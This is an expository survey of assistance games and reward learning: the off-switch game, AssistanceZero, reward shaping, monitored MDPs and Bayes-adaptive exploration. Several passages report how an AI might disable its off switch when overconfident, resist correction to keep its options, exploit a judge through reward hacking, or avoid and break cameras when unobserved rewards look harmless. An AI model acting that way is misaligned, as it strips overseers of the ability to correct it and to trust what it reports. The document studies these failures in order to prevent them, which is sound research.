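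The person has a reason to be informative too. An owner working alone might start with the nearest tins of paint, but an owner with a robot might lock up a chisel first, because the robot can learn from that and do the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is generally not the person's best strategy in such a game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) builds on this with models from cognitive science, in which the person acts as a teacher (pedagogic) and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching (pragmatic).

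Solving for both policies at once is much harder. The original method treated a complete plan for the person, with an action for every possible goal, as one action in a POMDP. With 5 actions and 10 possible goals, there are 5^10 plans, or nearly 10 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The method also works when the person isn't perfectly rational. It still planned over beliefs, and for years researchers solved only small games, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

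### When a robot benefits from an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* is about whether a robot would let a person stop it. The robot has a plan whose worth to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off. A rational person who knows U allows the plan only when U is positive, so the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

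$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(U,0)\bigr] - \max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U],0\bigr)\ \ge\ 0$$

For throwing away the chair parts, waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and acting has an expected value of 4.5, so Δ, the advantage of waiting, is 5. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a random draw of U before the game begins, which makes the off-switch game a standard game whose rules both players know.

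Waiting has an advantage because the person's decision depends on U. If the person presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 2.25, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

Real people are somewhere in between. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, which beats acting at once if e is below about 34%. But if the robot is 99.9% sure that the parts are rubbish, it will bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

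They also derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi'(U)\bigr] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′ is how quickly it rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, and the second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is uncertain and the person is good at distinguishing good plans from bad ones.

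Designers can't simply make the robot extremely uncertain. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it choose worse plans, especially when it had many to choose from. The model assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself.

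### Keeping options open until the goal arrives

Sometimes the robot can't ask, but it knows that someone will give it the goal later. For example, an Uber driver without a passenger should wait somewhere convenient for many likely trips. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this situation a delayed specification assistance game. They proved that the best policy before the goal arrives balances average reward with the ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be correct.

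If the robot learns the goal with a fixed probability p at each step, this becomes an ordinary MDP with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s)\bigr]$$

and a discount factor of (1−p)γ. V*_R(s) is the best return from state s under reward R. An MDP is far easier to solve than a POMDP.

Suppose an oak board will become either a shelf or a table top, with equal probability, and the owner will say which. If the robot leaves the board whole, it gets an average reward of 0 while it waits and a best return of 10 once it knows the goal. Cutting the board to shelf length makes the workshop a little tidier, which earns a reward of 1 per step. The best return once the robot knows the goal is then 12 for a shelf but 0 for a table top, or 6 on average. With p = 0.1, R′ is 1.0 for the whole board and 1.5 for the cut one, so the robot cuts it. With p = 0.5, the values are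 5 and 3.5, so the robot leaves it whole. As p approaches 0, the robot expects to learn nothing and maximises the average reward, as in the first result of this section.

Turner and colleagues used this criterion to score an existing method for avoiding side effects, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of random goals. In one small grid world, the agent could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. The agent received its true goal after ten steps, and they tested 1,000 randomly chosen true goals. The method scored higher than ordinary training for 78% of them. In a second world, where the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, the method scored higher for only 49%, and they couldn't explain the difference.

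This objective creates a risk because it counts the agent's options and not the owner's. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it stays able to pursue its current goal, or might move so far away that nobody can easily reach it.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a far larger assistance game, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the builder can see the plan. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Placing or breaking a block earns a shared reward of +1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it moves it further away.

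The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular reinforcement learning method that doesn't use a model. It easily learned to build a house when it knew the plan, but it failed as an assistant. The training signal was very noisy because the shared reward depends partly on what the builder does, and even a sensible guess about a hidden plan is sometimes wrong. Early on, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placement helped a little. However, an assistant with a separate reward might learn to keep the builder from placing blocks so it could place them itself.

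AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It adds two predictions to AlphaZero's network, both based on everything that has happened so far. One is the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house, and the other is the builder's next action.

These predictions replace the rules and the score that AlphaZero's tree search (MCTS) relied on. In each simulated step, the search selects an action for the assistant, samples one for the builder, and computes the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:

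$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

Here h is the history up to that point, and h′ also includes the simulated actions. For example, if the network predicts a 70% chance that a location needs a brick, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The search uses an average reward at each step, but it updates its prediction of the goal after every simulated action by the builder. It can therefore account for the benefit of waiting to learn more, which a planner with one fixed average can't.

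Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated builder on 1,000 houses that hadn't appeared in training. In the table, the builder's actions are placing or breaking blocks.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Builder's actions | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
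| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

Turning off the search during testing made no difference, so the advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation at that stage. As in most of the MuZero experiments, the search was useful mainly for training the policy. Without memory, the assistant's net contribution to the house was about zero, presumably because it couldn't combine clues from the builder's earlier actions.

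The simulated builder in these tests imitated people. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, then compared eight models of a builder. Two of the models used PPO or AlphaZero to build as efficiently as possible. These two predicted human actions poorly and finished houses much faster than people do. Assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with search, which built at about the same speed as people.

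In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. People needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing the remaining misplaced blocks after a builder broke one or two.

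This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. However, a dataset of houses provided the range of possible goals, and during training the program could score every block against the true plan. Designers of a workshop robot have neither a dataset of possible goals nor a true plan to score against. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with written task descriptions as goals, one language model playing the user, and another judging whether the task is complete. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But it could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which would bring back reward hacking.

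### If the robot misunderstands the person

A robot that infers the goal from what people do can cause harm if it misinterprets their behavior. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying several slot machines. In simulations, a robot with a correct model of this learning helped all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. A robot that assumed people already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than with no help.

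One reply is to model people's limitations as well as their goals. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that infers a person's cognitive limits from their actions while helping them, and decides which past observation to remind them of. This makes planning harder, because the assistant has to estimate what the person remembers as well as what is true.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines a different mistake, that of assuming people act as if the robot weren't there. In its example, a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two, and the person wants one of two shapes. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape but the robot gives it a probability of 20%.

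The person places a block at the side. This is the only correct move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second, so the person is twice as likely to make it if the first shape is the goal. The robot's probability for the first shape rises to 2 × 0.2/(2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 33%, so it still completes the second shape. If the person places a block on top instead, the first shape becomes impossible. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the second shape is above two thirds, the person cannot get the first one built.

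A robot reasons differently if it expects people to teach it. It concludes that a block at the side must mean the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made that clear by placing a block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step in games they call action-separable, where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by giving it. They also provide a fast algorithm that checks whether a game is action-separable.

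Earlier critics objected that this way of interpreting people fails if they aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the robot more responsive and so gives people more control. That is true for people who know the convention, but the objection still applies in their own example. Suppose 80% of people want the second shape and choose between its two good first moves at random. The literal robot builds the right shape for all of them, so it succeeds 80% of the time overall. The robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape for half of them, so it succeeds only 60% of the time, though it would always succeed if everyone taught. Designers would have to explain the convention to users or check that they follow it.

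### If the true goal isn't on the list

A robot can't learn a goal that it never considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design won't work well unless the robot initially gives some probability to a reward close to the true one. For example, if each square in Lavaland were described only by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of those three numbers would match what the designer wants.

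The robot may also become very confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the owner is worried about a dog, but the robot considers only two goals, keeping the cabinetmaker safe and keeping a child safe. If the two goals start out equally likely and each of the owner's actions is twice as likely under the child goal, the odds in favour of that goal are 1,024 to 1 after ten observations. The robot then locks the chisels away but leaves a bowl of glue on the floor, where the dog can reach it.

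Several researchers have tried to make assistance depend less on such a list. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids guessing the reward, because even a slightly wrong guess can lead to harmful behaviour. It trains the assistant to look several steps ahead and increase the person's influence over what happens. This is attractive when nobody can list the goals, but people sometimes want fewer options, as when a parent wants a cupboard that a child can't open.

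In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who play many rounds together and gradually learn to understand each other. The person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant needs no initial probabilities for the possible preferences. They give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for such repeated games. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a loss that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If both start with a shared way of translating the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the loss grows only as about √T. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

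This removes the need for a prior, but the assistant must see the true reward after every round, which a workshop robot doesn't. The assistant also learns by making mistakes, and with a total loss of T^(3/4) over T rounds, halving the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds. The preferences can't depend on what the assistant did earlier, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want.

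### If the robot becomes too sure

In the off-switch game, the robot loses its reason to wait as it becomes certain of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass the person unless the person is perfectly rational. Similarly, the robot with the chair parts stops asking once it thinks the chance that the owner treasures them is below 1%.

This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, since constant questions are a nuisance and people make mistakes too. But a robot with the wrong list of goals can become just as confident, and then it loses its reason to accept correction when correction is most needed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In an open-ended environment, that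 means leaving some probability for goals nobody has listed.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a partial solution. In their block game, a robot that expects teaching can correct its belief after a single human action, even if it starts 99% sure of the wrong shape. The more confident the robot is that people choose their actions carefully, the more easily they can correct it. However, this works only if the right shape is among those the robot already considers possible.

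## Rewards that arrive late or cannot be observed

During AssistanceZero's training, the program could score every block as soon as someone placed it. A workshop robot that glues a chair can't tell until much later whether the joint holds, and if the owner sells the chair, the robot may never find out. Late or missing feedback makes planning difficult even for a robot that knows exactly what its owner wants.

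Discounting gives late rewards very little weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is multiplied by 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. At that distance, a reward of 100 for a chair that lasts through its first dinner counts for less in a robot's planning than a reward of 1 for sweeping the floor now. Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the factor to 0.61, but the robot's model may not be accurate enough to plan that far ahead.

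### How a late reward affects an early choice

A value function can carry a late reward back to the choices that earned it. It does this by bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate with the help of another. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the estimate. Suppose building a chair has four stages, each with its own state, and the only reward is 1, earned by passing a test at the end. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 1.

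| After attempt | Cut | Glue | Clamp | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first attempt, only the test brings a reward, so only its estimate changes. On the second, clamping leads to a state with a value of 1, so the estimate for clamping becomes 0.9. The estimate for the first cut changes on the fourth attempt. At this rate, a chain of 500 steps would take 500 attempts, but replaying a recorded attempt backwards from the end updates every step in one pass.

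An α of 1 works only if the same action always has the same result. When results vary, α has to be smaller so that the estimates average over several attempts. With α = 0.5, the estimate for cutting is only 0.046 after four attempts.

If the robot reaches the goal only once, it learns nothing about states off the path it took, and it can't tell which of its actions mattered. For example, if it swept the floor before gluing, it credits both actions for the reward. If it never reaches the goal, every estimate stays at zero because there is no reward to pass back to earlier states. This can last a very long time because random attempts rarely produce a long correct sequence of actions.

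A small reward nearby makes this worse. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic test called River Swim, where an agent can swim left with the current for a reward of 0.1 or right against it for a reward of 1. Agents often settle for always swimming left.

### Adding rewards along the way

Designers can add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal but instead rode in a loop, collecting the progress reward again and again.

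Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, a number for how promising it is, and the agent receives the change in potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over H steps, almost all of these additions cancel, leaving γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0). The first term goes to zero as H grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the total return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same. Riding in a loop earns nothing extra, because the agent loses whatever it gained when it returns to where it started.

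For example, suppose the potentials at the four stages of the chair are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the potential of the finished chair is 0. Every correct step then scores 0, while wasting a step at the first stage immediately scores 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073. This removes the delay completely, but the designer must already know the true values. Ng and colleagues suggest rougher potentials, based on the subgoals reached so far or the distance to the goal.

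They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that even with certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves, potential-based rewards are still the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potential as its initial value estimates. So this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting with the rough initial guess that Sutton and Barto recommend.

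### A different reward for a limited planner

The guarantee covers the best policy, but a planner with little computing time may not find that policy. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) looked for the reward that a limited planner should plan with to earn the most true reward, even if the two rewards differ.

The usual way to help such a planner is to add a value estimate at the end of each simulated path. Sorg and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping, whose added rewards cancel along the path and leave only a value for the last state. A freely designed reward can also distinguish between two paths that start and end in the same state.

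They compared the two methods in 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. For a planner limited only by its search depth, using the true values at the end of each path fully corrected for that limit, so no designed reward could do better.

Designed rewards worked better than values added at the end of a path when the planner made other errors too. One planner sampled only two possible outcomes of each action. Another, an early form of MCTS called UCT, simulated 100 paths per move. Many of its early paths ran into pits, and their low returns stayed in the averages for otherwise good moves. A value at the end of a path can't easily correct mistakes made along it, and even the true values helped less as the search got deeper. With designed rewards, both planners behaved close to optimally at every depth tested.

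This supports the textbook's point that a limited agent may get closer to its designer's goal by pursuing a different one. But Sorg and colleagues found these rewards by adjusting them over tens of thousands of steps while observing the true reward. The adjusted rewards also compensate for the errors of one particular planner, so they could mislead a robot that later gets a faster computer.

### Planning in longer units

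A planner can also shorten the chain by choosing whole routines, such as "cut the board to length", instead of single movements. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined such a routine, called an option, by the states where it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it ends. Its value is

$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^k\max_{o'}Q(s_k,o')\bigr]$$

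where k is the number of steps that option o takes and s_k is the state where it ends. If options last 20 steps, a 500-step job takes only 25 decisions. With four choices at each, there are about 10^15 plans instead of 10^301, and a reward at the end gets back to the first decision in 25 updates instead of 500. The discount still counts single steps, however, so the reward keeps its weight of 0.0066.

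Many options are designed to reach a subgoal, and a badly chosen subgoal introduces a new error. Suppose the subgoal is a board of the right length, and the option is trained to reach it in as few steps as possible. A rough cut takes 5 steps but then needs 30 steps of sanding, while a clean cut takes 12 steps and needs no sanding. The option learned is the rough cut, so the job takes 35 steps instead of 12, however well the planner arranges its options.

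One remedy is to give the option a higher reward for ending in a better state. Another is to keep single actions available, but this brings back much of the search that options were meant to save. Sutton, Precup and Singh also proved that interrupting an option whenever another has a higher value never lowers the return if the values are accurate. Shaping is safer because a bad potential may slow learning but, unlike a bad set of options, can't rule out the best policy.

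Finding good subgoals is still hard for a machine. People supplied Dreamer 4's list of intermediate tasks and the intermediate pictures for V-JEPA 2's robot arm.

### Heavy discounting and the incentive to find out

The benefit of gathering information also comes later, so discounting shrinks it. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) tested this in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* with two planners. One optimized only reward, and the other also optimized a bonus equal to the expected reduction in its uncertainty, in nats (a unit of information).

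In the Diagnosis task, an agent must identify one of four conditions using tests that are right 80% of the time. Each test lowers the reward by 1. A correct diagnosis earns 10, and a wrong one loses 50. In the Bandit task, the agent picks one of four slot machines. The best gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1, and each inspection lowers the reward by 0.5. The table shows the average number of tests or inspections and how often the agent was right.

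| γ | Diagnosis, with bonus | Diagnosis, reward only | Bandit, with bonus | Bandit, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.8; 86.4% | 5.9; 88.0% | 2.1; 59.2% | 2.1; 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 6.1; 89.2% | 6.0; 88.2% | 2.1; 60.4% | 2.1; 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 9.9; 97.2% | 5.8; 90.2% | 5.0; 85.6% | 2.4; 63.6% |
| 1.00 | 9.7; 97.4% | 5.8; 89.6% | 5.2; 86.2% | 3.5; 70.0% |

Heavy discounting eliminated the effect of the bonus. Cooper and Velasquez explain that such discounting makes the effective horizon shorter than the number of observations needed. A rough calculation for the Bandit task points to the value lost by waiting. After two inspections, picking a machine is worth about 6.5, so one more step of delay loses 0.65 at γ = 0.90, 0.33 at 0.95 and 0.07 at 0.99. The bonus for an inspection is at most 0.19, which exceeds this loss only at γ = 0.99.

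The effect depends on the stakes. In a third task, a wrong guess lost 100 points, and both planners were right at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. But a robot that discounts heavily generally has less reason to ask its owner a question whose answer helps later.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Some rewards never reach the agent. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as if the owner were home, but nobody tells the robot. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe such situations with two linked processes.

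The environment is an ordinary MDP that produces a reward r^E at every step. The monitor decides whether the agent sees it. It has its own states, such as whether a camera is on, its own actions, such as asking the owner, and its own reward r^M, often a small penalty for using it. The agent receives

$$\hat r_t=\begin{cases} r^E_t & \text{if the monitor shows the reward}\\ \bot & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

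The symbol ⊥ means "not observed". The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum of r^E + r^M, including the rewards it does not observe.

If the robot treated ⊥ as zero, a spill out of sight would look better than a spill in front of the camera, and the robot would have a reason to avoid cameras or break them. Parisi and colleagues also explain why treating the reward as late isn't enough. The owner may find the puddle hours afterwards, so the robot would have to remember everything that might have caused it, and if the floor dries before the owner sees it, the reward never arrives.

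A monitored MDP is called solvable if a single policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent could ever observe. If the owner never inspects the attic, the problem may be unsolvable, because the robot can't find out whether tidying the attic is good or bad. If the agent never sees any rewards, the problem is hopeless, because any policy could be best.

### Why optimism can fail

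Many learning agents explore optimistically, starting with high estimates for actions they haven't tried. The rewards they observe then bring these estimates down to the right level. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when rewards are hidden.

In one example, an agent starts in a corridor next to a small coin, with a large coin at the far end. It can observe the coins' rewards only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects an equally high reward from both coins, so it goes to the nearer one. It can't observe the reward there, so its estimate never falls and it keeps going back. It never pushes the button because it expects only a penalty from doing so.

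If no button could reveal the reward, the agent might search forever. A common method adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward, where N is the number of times the agent has observed the reward and β scales the bonus. After 100 observations, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. If the reward is never visible, N doesn't grow, so the bonus never shrinks.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling separate exploring from earning rewards. Their agent regularly picks the action it has tried least and travels to it using a second value function, which is rewarded only for getting there, a reward the agent can always observe. In tests on small grid worlds with several kinds of monitor, only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random made the purely optimistic agent settle on worse policies. However, their guarantee requires every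 reward to be visible under some conditions.

### Searching for a reward and then giving up

The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues also handles rewards that are never visible. It learns a model of both the environment and the monitor, and combines three ideas:

1. It adds exploration bonuses to the rewards it has observed and to the parts of its model that are still uncertain.
2. If it has never observed the reward for an action, it assumes the lowest possible reward.
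3. In some episodes, it ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen.

Without the third idea, the second would discourage the agent from trying actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the algorithm estimates that the chance of seeing it is at most 1 − e^(−β/n). With β = 3, this limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying. In the experiments, the number of search episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

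Kazemipour and colleagues proved that the agent behaves almost as well as possible under these worst-case assumptions on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number is at most proportional to

$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, ε is the tolerated loss, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. If a camera shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as high. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 100,000 times as high, so distant rewards make the guarantee much weaker.

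In one test, an agent had to reach a treasure while avoiding squares with a hidden penalty of 10. With the new algorithm, the agent learned to avoid these squares even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. With the earlier method of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, it kept visiting them. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. The new algorithm did better than the earlier method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and equally well on the other five.

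Like other pessimistic planners, the agent misses good rewards that it cannot observe. For example, a workshop robot might avoid working in any corner without a camera. The algorithm also counts visits to each state, so it works only when the states can be listed.

### Choosing which rewards to reveal

If the owner has time to judge only a little of the robot's work, it matters which part they judge. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *Which Rewards Matter?* using recorded behaviour. They reveal the rewards for a limited number of states, set the others to zero or the lowest possible reward, and train a policy on the result.

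The most useful rewards guided the agent along the best path or helped it recover after leaving that path. When the states to label were chosen well, agents learned near-optimal policies from far fewer labels than full labelling would need. For chair repair, this suggests judging the main steps and the common mistakes, such as gluing a joint crooked. But finding the best set of states takes many trials, since even with only 20 states there are 15,504 ways to choose 5. Simple rules, such as labelling the most frequent states, worked well in some tasks and badly in others.

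### Guessing hidden rewards from similar situations

A robot that has learned to water plants in the kitchen could probably water them in the bedroom too. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a neural network on the rewards an agent had seen and used its predictions wherever the reward was hidden. Their simulated robot looks after eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 squares. Its reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for watering a wet one, and -0.2 for wetting the floor.

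In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward, but asking carried a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it soon stopped asking and watered the plants almost perfectly. A robot that treated hidden rewards as zero never stopped asking, and one that ignored steps with hidden rewards asked every time it watered something.

In the second experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, this problem is unsolvable, because watering plants on the right might be bad and the robot would not see those rewards. The robot correctly watered them anyway. The model's average squared error for hidden rewards was 1.004 times its error for visible ones, so it predicted both almost equally well.

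Accurate predictions of average rewards can't always replace the actual rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) concerns agents that balance several rewards and base their choices on how much of each they have earned so far. Suppose a robot needs at least 5 points for safety, and a repair earns either 2 or 8. A robot that sees the result knows whether it needs to do more, but one that relies on a model predicting the average of 5 would see no need to do more even if the repair earned only 2.

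Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the unmonitored half of the room. Watering a cactus loses 1 point, but the robot never saw that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The model's error on hidden rewards was now over two billion times its error on visible ones, mainly because it predicted the visible ones almost perfectly. Predicting +1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4, but that is enough to make the robot water cacti it should avoid.

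To fix this, they used k-of-N planning, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues had used to make agents ask for help with unfamiliar images. They trained 500 reward models on the visible rewards and planned for either the worst five of ten models or, more cautiously, only the worst one. This time the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the other half also had unfamiliar plants. The ordinary robot watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants in the monitored half. Both cautious versions watered that new kind about 80% less often than the ordinary robot did, and watered familiar plants slightly more often.

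Most of that improvement came from one kind of plant, since the ordinary robot rarely or never watered the others. The robot had also seen that some things shouldn't be watered. If it had seen only thirsty plants, all 500 models might have predicted that a cactus needs water.

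## Exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

The plant-watering robot could find out whether a cactus needs water by watering one. If the cactus died, the owner could buy another. A workshop robot could test whether a new solvent is safe near the heater, but if the test started a fire, it would destroy the workshop. Before each trial, an agent has to weigh the information it would gain against the damage it might do.

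### Beliefs as part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) turns this choice into an ordinary planning problem. Each of its states has two parts, the physical situation s and the history h of everything the agent has observed so far. The history determines what the agent believes about the rules. For a list of possible rules M, the probability of the next state is

$$P^+(\langle s',h'\rangle \mid \langle s,h\rangle,a)=\sum_M P(M\mid h)\,P_M(s'\mid s,a)$$

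P(M | h) is the probability of the rules M given the history h, P_M(s′ | s, a) is the probability of s′ under those rules, and h′ is h with a and s′ added. A BAMDP is a POMDP whose hidden part is the rules, which do not change. Since the belief is part of the state, a planner that looks ahead also predicts what it will learn.

Suppose the robot repairs chairs, and its usual glue earns a reward of 5 per repair. A new glue has a 20% chance of earning 10 every time and an 80% chance of earning nothing, and one repair shows which. With γ = 0.9, always using the usual glue is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If the new glue is good, the robot keeps using it, which is worth 100. If it is bad, the robot earns nothing for one repair and goes back to the usual glue, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. Trying the new glue is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56.

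The trial lowers the expected reward of the current repair from 5 to 2 but raises the expected value of all later repairs from 45 to 54. That gain of 9 is the value of the information, and, as with asking about the chair parts, it comes from being able to act on the answer. If the robot had to choose one glue forever, the new one would be worth only 20.

The trial is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.75, an effective horizon of more than four repairs. *VariBAD* (2019) states that the best policy in a BAMDP explores only to the extent that exploring raises the expected return within the horizon. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on an edible weed, next to a bush that has better food 10% of the time. If the caterpillar discounts future rewards heavily, its best policy is to never check the bush.

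Information that can't improve a later decision has no value. Agents that earn a bonus for surprising observations can get stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random. A planner that solved the BAMDP would walk away, because knowing the last channel doesn't help it earn more reward.

### Optimism and posterior sampling

Solving a BAMDP exactly is feasible only for small problems. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the number of belief states grows exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. With four actions and five possible results of each, a history can continue in 20 ways at every step, so there are about 10^13 possible histories after ten steps.

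Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) approximated the solution with MCTS in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Each simulation picks one set of rules at random from the agent's current belief and follows it to the end, so the program doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree. They proved that the estimated values approach the correct ones as the number of simulations grows. In a standard maze test, their program earned an average of 965, while the best earlier result was 818.

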